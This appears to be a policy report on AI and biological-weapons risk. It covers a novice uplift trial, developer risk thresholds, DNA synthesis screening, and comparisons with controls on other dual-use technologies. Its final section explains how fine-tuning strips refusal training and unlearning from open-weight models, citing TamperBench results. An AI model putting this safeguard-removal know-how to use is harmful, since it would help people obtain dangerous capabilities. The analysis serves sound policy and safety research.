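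With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Even at the upper end, the success rate with AI would have been about 17% (2.62 × 6.6%). Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They calculated that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

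Other results favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this comparison is weaker because participants chose whether to keep attending. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days earlier and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

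AI was less helpful where participants needed exact details. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the internet group. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in AI, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

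These findings partly support both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. Few people completed the full sequence, even with a well-equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, so they faced obstacles other than a lack of information. But more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill thought to require a mentor. The popularity of YouTube also suggests that video can teach some things that are hard to put in writing, and a video is as easy to copy as any other file. Some tacit knowledge may therefore spread more easily than it did in the Soviet period.

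The trial only partly reproduced what a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only four hours a day and could not ask another person for help. Two of the funders, the nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, advised on the trial but had no authority over its design.

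The trial's most important limitation for judging present risks is the age of its models, which dated from mid-2025. GPT-5, the newest model that participants could use for more than a few days, arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues write that their results may be unsuitable for estimating the worst case, particularly if later models come with easier interfaces or tools that automate laboratory work. The trial is good evidence that models' strong performance on written biology tests in 2025 did not translate into large gains for beginners, but it provides much less evidence about the models of late 2026.

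### Anthropic's biology thresholds in 2026

For newer models, most public evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines them as follows:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
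- **CB-2:** the model can replace the rare human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-funded team could then do without one of the few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the CB-1 threshold. It describes this as a cautious choice because it cannot say with full confidence whether a model has reached that threshold. It therefore applies classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the weights. With these safeguards, it considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

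The decisions on CB-2 were closer. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 when it released the model in June, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for new weapons. The following month, the company placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, citing the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert was likely to notice.

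In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, agrees with the decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to produce their research plans without it. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. However, the graders gave no plan more than three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz expects a sudden improvement in some future model and doubts that tests like these would reveal it in advance.

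A company can reasonably treat a model as having reached CB-1 even though the trial found no significant effect. Anthropic was assessing models about a year newer, and has reason to be cautious, since wrongly calling a model safe could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. But its evaluations consist largely of written tests and experts' ratings of plans, which do not measure how well a novice works with living cells. Its reviewers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' suggestion that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong answer.

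Anthropic's thresholds guide only its own decisions. The developer of an open-weight model with the same abilities could not enforce the safeguards Anthropic attaches to CB-1.

### Small biological design models

Biological design models matter here as well as chatbots. They learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. Medical researchers use them to study diseases and develop drugs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2022 experiment in which a model produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours, some of them more deadly than known chemical weapons. These were computer designs that someone would still have had to make and test.

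Many design models are small. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, has about 93 million parameters, whereas the language model GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion. A specialised model can be this small because it does not have to learn languages, programming or general knowledge. One GPU is often enough to run it, and a university laboratory may be able to adapt it.

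Controls based on computing power can miss a small, specialised model that is dangerous. Governments have often based these controls on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because developers can calculate it before testing the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The protein model ESM3 took about 10²⁴, a tenth of that threshold, and may be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

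A 2023 US executive order required developers to report general AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a threshold 1,000 times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold that low covers a great deal of ordinary medical research, and the number of operations does not distinguish a model for designing vaccines from one that could make a virus more dangerous. Chip controls also do little to restrict models that need only a few older chips.

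*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological security, treats biological data, design tools and DNA synthesis as separate subjects for regulation alongside general AI models. Restricting the most dangerous data might prevent a design model from learning certain skills, much as data filtering is meant to do for a chatbot. However, data already published is as hard to recall as released model weights.

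Design models probably help experts more than novices at present, because a user has to know what to ask for, judge whether a design is plausible and make it in a laboratory. General models could narrow this gap by operating the specialised tools for novices. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory procedures. Such errors were among the weaknesses that held back participants in their trial.

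### DNA synthesis as a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a point where someone can stop misuse because it depends on a scarce input or a small group of suppliers. Companies that make DNA to order can serve as one, since laboratories commonly buy from them. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. It can also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. These checks apply whether the customer got the sequence from a colleague, a published paper or an AI model.

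*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of screening nucleic acid orders to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s private organisations developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily. The US government went further in April 2024 with the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which required scientists with federal funding for the life sciences to buy from suppliers that followed its rules. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework.

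The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using a system that the US standards agency NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

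The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against an entire institution.

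The greatest gap is that these obligations depend on federal money, so private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Responsible suppliers bear costs that less careful competitors avoid, which is one reason major American DNA companies support a law covering the whole market. A later president could also change the policy without Congress, and NIST's duties depend on available funding.

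Several scientists described other gaps to the journal *Science*, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but criticised the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that scientists can modify DNA without ordering it from a supplier, and that many older benchtop machines remain in use. The government encourages manufacturers to take these machines back but does not require them to. The rules also apply only in the United States.

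No federal law requires every American supplier to screen. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The House has a related bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in 2027. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

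Other governments are working on similar rules. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American policy with efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that requirements for selling to American customers could lead foreign suppliers to screen even without an international treaty.

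Screening by only some providers would still make an attack harder. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which include having more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers, and having 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of providers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a provider at random would be caught 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Buyers would avoid detection if they knew which companies did not screen, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it hard to find out which providers might let an order through.

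A failed attempt to order DNA can also alert the authorities, because under the new American rules, verified screening systems report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. Someone experimenting with an open-weight model at home can fail hundreds of times without anybody noticing. This advantage depends on enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA synthesis controls and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but warns that governments lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up as the technical barriers fall.

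### Where the contrast breaks down

Copying an AI model is less clearly different from making a biological weapon each time when the model helps to make the weapon. Anyone who copies the model then also gets part of the knowledge needed to make the weapon, but must still do the laboratory work.

Suppose that a project succeeds only if the plan is right and the physical work succeeds, and that the overall chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. A hypothetical novice with a 20% chance of having the right plan and a 5% chance of completing the physical work would have a 1% chance of success. Perfect advice about the plan would raise that chance to 5%, but no further. The same advice would raise an expert's chance by only a quarter if the expert's plan was already right 80% of the time. If the advice also led ten times as many novices to attempt the project, the expected number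 of successes among novices would be 50 times as high, even though 95% of their attempts would fail.

In practice, the two probabilities are not independent. An adviser that can explain from a photograph what went wrong may also improve the physical work. The AI group's results in the cell task are consistent with this. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge, argues that some knowledge can help people get past obstacles to obtaining materials and equipment. It also questions how long those obstacles will last as laboratories automate and outside companies run experiments for paying customers. A person who can send instructions to an automated laboratory needs less manual skill, but the company that owns the laboratory can then check the customer.

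For now, governments and companies can stop a biological attack at its physical steps, even if they don't control the AI model. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order even if the customer planned it with a model that has no safeguards left. An attack on a computer system usually requires no comparable purchase, because the attacker can find a weakness, write the exploit and use it from the same computer.

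## What other dual-use technologies show about prevention

A DNA supplier can stop some biological attacks because the attacker needs something that only certain companies sell. For decades, governments have looked for similar points of control in other dual-use technologies. They have had the most success with nuclear weapons, which need a rare material, and much less with encryption software, which anyone could copy. AI shares some features with nuclear weapons and others with encryption software.

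### A test for chokepoints

An input is a chokepoint for a particular kind of misuse if it meets three conditions:

- Every practical route to the harm requires it.
- It has so few suppliers that a government, or several governments together, can supervise them all.
- The suppliers or inspectors can recognise misuse well enough to stop it.

Many inputs meet only some of these conditions. Every hacker needs electricity, for example, but a power company cannot tell a hacker's laptop from anyone else's.

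Five questions help to compare technologies: whether misuse needs a scarce physical input, how many makers there are, whether other people can see the misuse, whether anyone can recall a copy, and how much harm one failure does. The first three show whether a chokepoint exists, and the last two show how important it is.

Controls can also succeed to different degrees. They can prevent misuse permanently, delay it, or do neither but still make it require more money, skill or risk.

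### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is fairly common, but less than 1% of it is the form a bomb requires. Enriching it usually takes thousands of centrifuges, precisely made machines that spin at very high speed. Plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to separate it from used fuel. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Exporting countries also restrict sales of the equipment used to produce fissile material.

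Libya tried to get around these controls with help from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer who ran a smuggling network. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes the attempt. By 1981 Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate. Khan offered to sell it centrifuge technology in 1984, but Libyan officials thought the scientific and industrial demands were too great. They agreed to a purchase in 1991, but a United Nations embargo the next year left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai.

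Libya tried again in 1995. It successfully tested a single centrifuge in 2000 and ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type, but the shipments that arrived did not include the rotating parts. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. The IAEA concluded that Libya lacked the capability to make the components. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, after more than 20 years, it had produced no enriched uranium.

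Libya therefore had ore, money and a weapon design, but lacked the one input governments had concentrated on controlling. But the controls had large gaps. Libya hid much of its work from inspectors, and the network obtained parts and equipment through companies and other organisations in 13 countries.

Controls on the designs failed. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) describes more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files that Swiss investigators seized from three members of the Tinner family, who had worked with Khan. The files took up less than a thousandth of the space of Kimi K3's weights, and they included designs for warheads that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one in Libya's documents. The Swiss government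 destroyed the files, but a senior IAEA official doubted that these were the only copies.

Nuclear controls have delayed some countries and probably stopped others. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Those nine include Pakistan and North Korea, so a determined government can build them despite the controls. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb.

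### Chemical weapons

The closest equivalent of fissile material in chemistry is a precursor, a chemical used to make a poison gas or nerve agent. Precursors are much easier to find than enriched uranium because many also go into products such as pesticides and plastics. In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, having bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from foreign companies. In response, some exporting countries formed the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export controls.

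The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, requires members to declare any chemical weapons they have, as well as industrial sites that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can then compare the declarations with what they find. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total.

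The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later held its government responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Governments can't use precursor controls to make chlorine scarce, because water companies around the world use it to make drinking water safe.

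Groups outside government have also made chemical weapons. Before the convention came into force, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought ingredients for its sarin through companies it controlled. Islamic State made crude mustard gas while it held territory in Iraq and Syria. Neither group came close to the scale of a national programme. The controls eliminated most national stockpiles and made production harder to hide, but they made small attacks harder without ruling them out.

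Physical requirements are also the main reason Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, expect AI to change the spread of weapons of mass destruction gradually. For chemical weapons, they foresee incremental gains. They surveyed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and held a workshop on the following five to ten years. They relied on expert opinion because there are few historical cases of AI contributing to such weapons, so their forecast could prove too cautious or too alarming.

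### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It protects bank payments and private conversations, but it can also hide the messages of criminals and foreign armies. The US government long treated encryption products as military goods that companies needed permission to export. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to monitor and influence the products that companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that, in the long run, they would lose some of their ability to read foreign messages.

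From 1992, companies could export ordinary software fairly easily if its encryption keys were only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. One computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in 13 days, and a thousand such computers would need 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same thousand computers would need about 10²² years.

A free program soon showed how hard the policy was to enforce. In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann published PGP, which encrypts email, and copies spread around the world. *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, his statement for a lawsuit against the export rules, describes a three-year criminal investigation by US customs. The investigation ended without charges in January 1996. By then PGP was the most widely used email encryption in the world.

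The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a book in a typeface that scanners could read. The government had previously classed printed encryption code as public information, but when another programmer asked to export a floppy disk with essentially the same code as a book, officials classed the disk as a military article. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, activists later bought a newer version of PGP as 12 printed volumes containing 6,000 pages of code, and took them to Norway to scan back into a working program. This was legal because the export ban did not cover books.

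Foreign developers did not need American code to build encryption products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in a survey 17 months earlier. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, and their average quality was comparable to that of American products. The German company Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the export controls, paid for part of the survey, but independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Schneier (2016), in *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, found that two-thirds of the 619 organisations selling encryption products were outside the United States.

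The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000. The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most non-government customers after a technical review. Exports to seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism remained banned. Programmers could publish open source code without a review if they told the government where to find it. In a statement from the U.S. Commerce Department (2000), Commerce Secretary William Daley said the policy adjusted the rules to "marketplace realities".

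In 2001 the U.S. Commerce Department still argued that the export controls "can be very effective", because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The argument has some merit, since millions of people abroad used the weak keys that came with their American browsers. But anyone who wanted strong encryption, including criminals, could get it elsewhere, so the controls mainly delayed its use among people who had not looked for it.

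The export rules also left a lasting weakness. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short encryption keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could exploit this to read supposedly secure connections. Those exposed included Americans, whom the rules had never been meant to restrict.

### Leaked hacking tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a weakness in Microsoft Windows, and kept it secret until someone obtained a copy. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online.

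The first major attack, WannaCry, came 28 days later. It locked people's files, demanded payment, and spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals and clinics in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. On 27 June Russian military hackers launched NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it soon reached multinational companies and caused about $10 billion of damage, by the US government's estimate.

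Nobody could take back the copies of EternalBlue, but they became less useful with each computer that was patched. Many organisations had still not installed the patch when WannaCry struck 59 days after its release, or when NotPetya struck 105 days after. NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords, so it reached some patched computers on networks where others were vulnerable.

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates export controls, extended them to hacking tools, specifically systems for creating and operating "intrusion software". The main concern was companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. When the United States published draft rules in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a weakness to a foreign company or discuss an exploit with a colleague abroad. The government withdrew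 the draft, and in 2017 Wassenaar members exempted this kind of defensive work. The American rules did not take effect until 2022.

These controls may restrict a company that applies for export licences, but they could not have prevented WannaCry or NotPetya. The attackers were working for governments and did not need to buy EternalBlue. The NSA alone had been responsible for keeping it secret, and the agency has far more experience of protecting secrets than any AI company.

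### Copying banknotes

In the 1990s, colour copiers, scanners and home printers made it much easier to forge money. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) reports that digital equipment was involved in fewer than 20% of the counterfeiting operations that US authorities shut down in 1995. By 2001 the proportion had reached 93%.

Central banks responded by asking the makers of this equipment to help. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a system that stops computers and imaging devices from capturing or reproducing protected banknotes. According to Currency News, the equipment recognises a digital watermark in the note's artwork. The central banks gave manufacturers the detection software for free. According to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), Adobe added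 it to Photoshop in October 2003, and many digital colour copiers also had it. The Federal Reserve would not disclose how many companies took part.

The system that blocks copying of banknotes depends on a few manufacturers, who adopted it voluntarily. They had little reason to refuse, since few honest customers need a perfect copy of a banknote. Detecting banknotes is also easier than what most safeguards have to do, because a central bank designs its own notes and can add a mark for machines to find.

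Digital counterfeiting continued anyway. According to the National Research Council, inkjet printers, laser printers and copiers accounted for about 54% of the value of counterfeits found in the US in fiscal year 2005. The share was nearly 60% in 2013, a decade after Photoshop gained the detection software, according to Secret Service figures in Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014). It might have been higher without the system, but people could clearly still print counterfeit money at home.

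Counterfeits nonetheless remain rare. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) estimates that no more than one in 40,000 US notes is counterfeit, compared with one in 10,000 in an estimate from 2005 data. Judson partly credits more secure notes and public education. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that the authorities withdrew 14 counterfeits per million genuine euro notes in 2025, and that most were easy to detect. These figures do not show how much the software contributed, because the notes also improved over the same period.

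A counterfeiter also has to get past more than one check. A fake note earns nothing until someone accepts it, and a shop assistant or a machine may spot it first. Each fake that gets through causes only a small loss. Americans lost $102 million to counterfeit notes in fiscal 2023, or about 30 cents per person. A safeguard that stops only some casual offenders can be worthwhile when the rest do so little harm.

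### Where AI fits

AI needs two entries in a comparison of these cases, because training a leading model and using a finished one require very different resources.

| | Scarce physical input? | How many makers? | Can others see misuse? | Can anyone recall a copy? | Cost of one failure | Effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Yes, fissile material | Few countries | Often, through inspections and intelligence | Designs no, material sometimes | Potentially a city | Long delay, some prevention |
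| **Chemical weapons** | Partly, some precursors | Many chemical companies | Sometimes | Recipes no, declared stocks yes | Up to thousands of lives | Fewer stockpiles, higher cost |
| **Encryption software** | No | Hundreds of organisations | Rarely | No | Loss of access to some messages | Delay, mainly for casual users |
| **Leaked hacking tools** | No | Few at first, then anyone with a copy | Usually only after an attack | No, but repairs make copies less useful | Up to billions of dollars | Little effect on the 2017 attacks |
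| **Banknote copying** | Partly, special paper and inks | Few makers of copiers and leading image software | When someone checks a note | Individual notes yes | Usually the value of the note | Higher cost for casual offenders |
| **Training a leading AI model** | Yes, advanced chips | Few developers | Large data centres are hard to hide | Not after the weights spread | Many people may gain the capability | Some delay, of disputed length |
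| **Finished AI weights** | Only the chips to run them | Anyone can copy them | Rarely on private computers | No | From one fraud to a major attack | Depends on safeguards and outside defences |

Training a leading model, like enriching uranium, requires expensive equipment from a few suppliers, large amounts of electricity and buildings that satellites can photograph. Export controls on chips already make use of this similarity. Inspectors could in principle visit large data centres to check what their owners are training.

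Unlike enriched uranium, however, a trained AI model can be copied. Suppose that 20 countries or companies secretly break the rules and inspectors catch 19 of them. If the twentieth has an enrichment plant that can supply two bombs a year, the failure is serious but limited. If the twentieth trains a dangerous AI model and publishes it, everyone with suitable hardware can have the capability immediately. Controls on training therefore need a higher success rate than nuclear controls to keep a capability scarce.

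AI training methods improve much faster than uranium enrichment does, so any limit on chips or computing power that is strict enough today will be too loose later unless governments keep lowering it. The physics of enrichment has not changed since Khan's time, and although centrifuges have improved, a country still needs many of them.

Once training is over, the weights are much more like encryption software, because they are easy to copy and impossible to recall. Exporting them as a book, as people did with code, would be less practical, because Kimi K3 would fill about 520 million pages at 3,000 characters a page and one character per byte. A fast internet connection makes printing unnecessary anyway. Legal protection is also less clear for weights than for source code. A US appeals court held in 2000 that the constitutional right to free speech protects source code, which people can read,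 but weights are billions or trillions of numbers with no obvious meaning to a reader.

AI differs from PGP mainly in the hardware needed to run the largest models, since PGP worked on a home computer. But the companies that rent out this hardware are only a weak chokepoint, because they may have no good way to tell harmful work from ordinary work without looking at customers' private data.

*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that nuclear-style verification is no longer enough, because capable models can run on local hardware where nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards. It suggests treating the added risk that AI companies impose on everyone else like pollution, and taxing each company based on how much its model could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies could reduce the tax by adding safeguards or helping to prevent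 the spread of weapons.

Such a tax could influence a developer before it publishes a model, when its decision still affects every future copy. The tax would not affect copies already on people's computers, and developers could move to countries without it. Pan and Cheng accept that it may be impossible to quantify the risk precisely. They are also too pessimistic about verification for the largest models, because the hardware for these models is still expensive and fairly easy to find.

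### Objections to the comparison

Encryption mainly protects people, so it is a poor guide to the harm that follows when controls on other software fail. Zimmermann notes that Amnesty International used PGP, as did organisations protecting witnesses to human rights abuses in the Balkans, Burma and Guatemala. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, so the failure of the export controls was arguably good for the world. But with AI, as with encryption, a government cannot keep useful software inside its borders once the public has copies and foreign companies can make their own.

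Supporters of open-weight models can reply that AI also protects people, so it is more like encryption than nerve gas, and strict controls would sacrifice some of that protection. But a model can help a criminal commit a crime, not just hide it as encryption does. The balance between protection and harm could therefore differ between AI capabilities, even within the same set of weights.

Another difference is that people can improve an AI model after its release. EternalBlue became less useful as people patched their computers, and a leaked warhead design does not improve on its own. Someone who downloads a model's weights can connect them to better tools, let them work longer on each task or train them further, as Z.ai did to turn GLM-5.2 into a model much better at hacking. So a developer that tests a model before publishing it may underestimate what people will be able to do with it a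 year later.

Defenders can improve as well, and may have newer closed models. If they repair weaknesses faster than attackers can find them, an old open-weight model could become less dangerous over time despite the improvements. The EternalBlue case is only partly reassuring. A single patch blocked that exploit, but many organisations failed to install it within two months of its release, and a model that can find new weaknesses has no single flaw to patch.

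The banknote case has a different limitation. Photoshop can look for a mark that central banks deliberately put on banknotes, but a harmful request to an AI model carries no such mark. Blocking copies of banknotes also inconveniences almost nobody, whereas blocking most dangerous AI capabilities would also hinder legitimate uses.

It is also hard to know how much the controls prevented. Some countries decided against nuclear weapons because an ally promised to defend them, and most governments consider chemical weapons both repugnant and of limited military use. Bajema and Zarka stress that a greater ability to make a weapon does not automatically lead anyone to make it, because intent matters too. If so, the number of people able to misuse AI could grow much faster than the number who do.

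The history of counterfeiting is a reason to be cautious about that argument. Before home printers, a forger needed a printing press and the training to use it. The National Research Council describes a newer group of "opportunist" counterfeiters, with a median age of perhaps 18, who print a few notes at home when they want them. They were responsible for the largest increase in counterfeit $20 notes passed in the United States. Most of them would probably never have learned to run a press, but they were willing to forge money once they could do it with equipment they already had.

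## Safeguards trained into the model

Central banks could ask the makers of copiers and image software to build banknote detection into their products. The developer of an open-weight model can also build in safeguards, but only through training. How long these safeguards last depends on how much work it takes to remove them, which varies greatly between methods.

### What each method changes in the weights

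In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents and acquires most of its knowledge. In later stages, developers train it to follow instructions, use tools and behave as they want. Developers filter data before pretraining, but they usually apply refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant training after the model has learned the dangerous material.

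Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests, but it does not push the model to lose what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and others, which found that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's underlying abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves. A little more training can bring a hidden ability back.

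Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. The developer trains the model on two sets of text, one harmless and one dangerous. In circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of this kind, the training keeps the model's internal calculations the same for the harmless text but changes those for the dangerous text so that they no longer carry useful information. Researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that these methods were supposed to have removed, so the name "unlearning" is an overstatement.

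In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model for harm, measures how much of the harmful behaviour comes back, and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt restores less of it. Ideally, no small change to the finished weights would restore the behaviour.

With data filtering, the weights never adjust to the dangerous documents, so an attacker has nothing hidden to bring back.

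Training a model to hide a dangerous ability protects less than never teaching it that ability. Suppose a model has learned 10,000 dangerous facts but refuses to discuss them. Training it on a few dozen examples of compliance may be enough to make all 10,000 available again, because the examples only have to undo the refusals. If the developer had filtered the same facts out of the training data, an attacker would need text containing each of them and enough computing power to train the model on all of it.

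Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from the research so far that filtering can produce lasting safeguards when developers remove material about a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering has worked less well against simple tendencies, such as producing abusive language, and against very narrow scientific topics.

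### How easily people remove refusals

The broadest test of refusal training is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI. The team altered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using nine methods. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings to find the most damaging one. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added special defences.

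The researchers scored each altered model from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An alteration counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This excluded models that complied with every request but had become useless. When they dropped the condition, one Qwen model became highly compliant, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

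All 21 models failed, with the worst alteration pushing each above 0.74. Models with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Even harmless retraining, which a company might do to adapt a model to its own work, made the models somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests, so a company can weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes these 21 open-weight models as some of the most popular, but they were not the most capable of 2026. None had more than eight billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials on two larger models, and size gave no protection. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its eight-billion-parameter relative under the same type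 of attack. But the scores measure willingness to help and the quality of the writing, so a small model that agrees to explain a dangerous procedure may still explain it wrongly.

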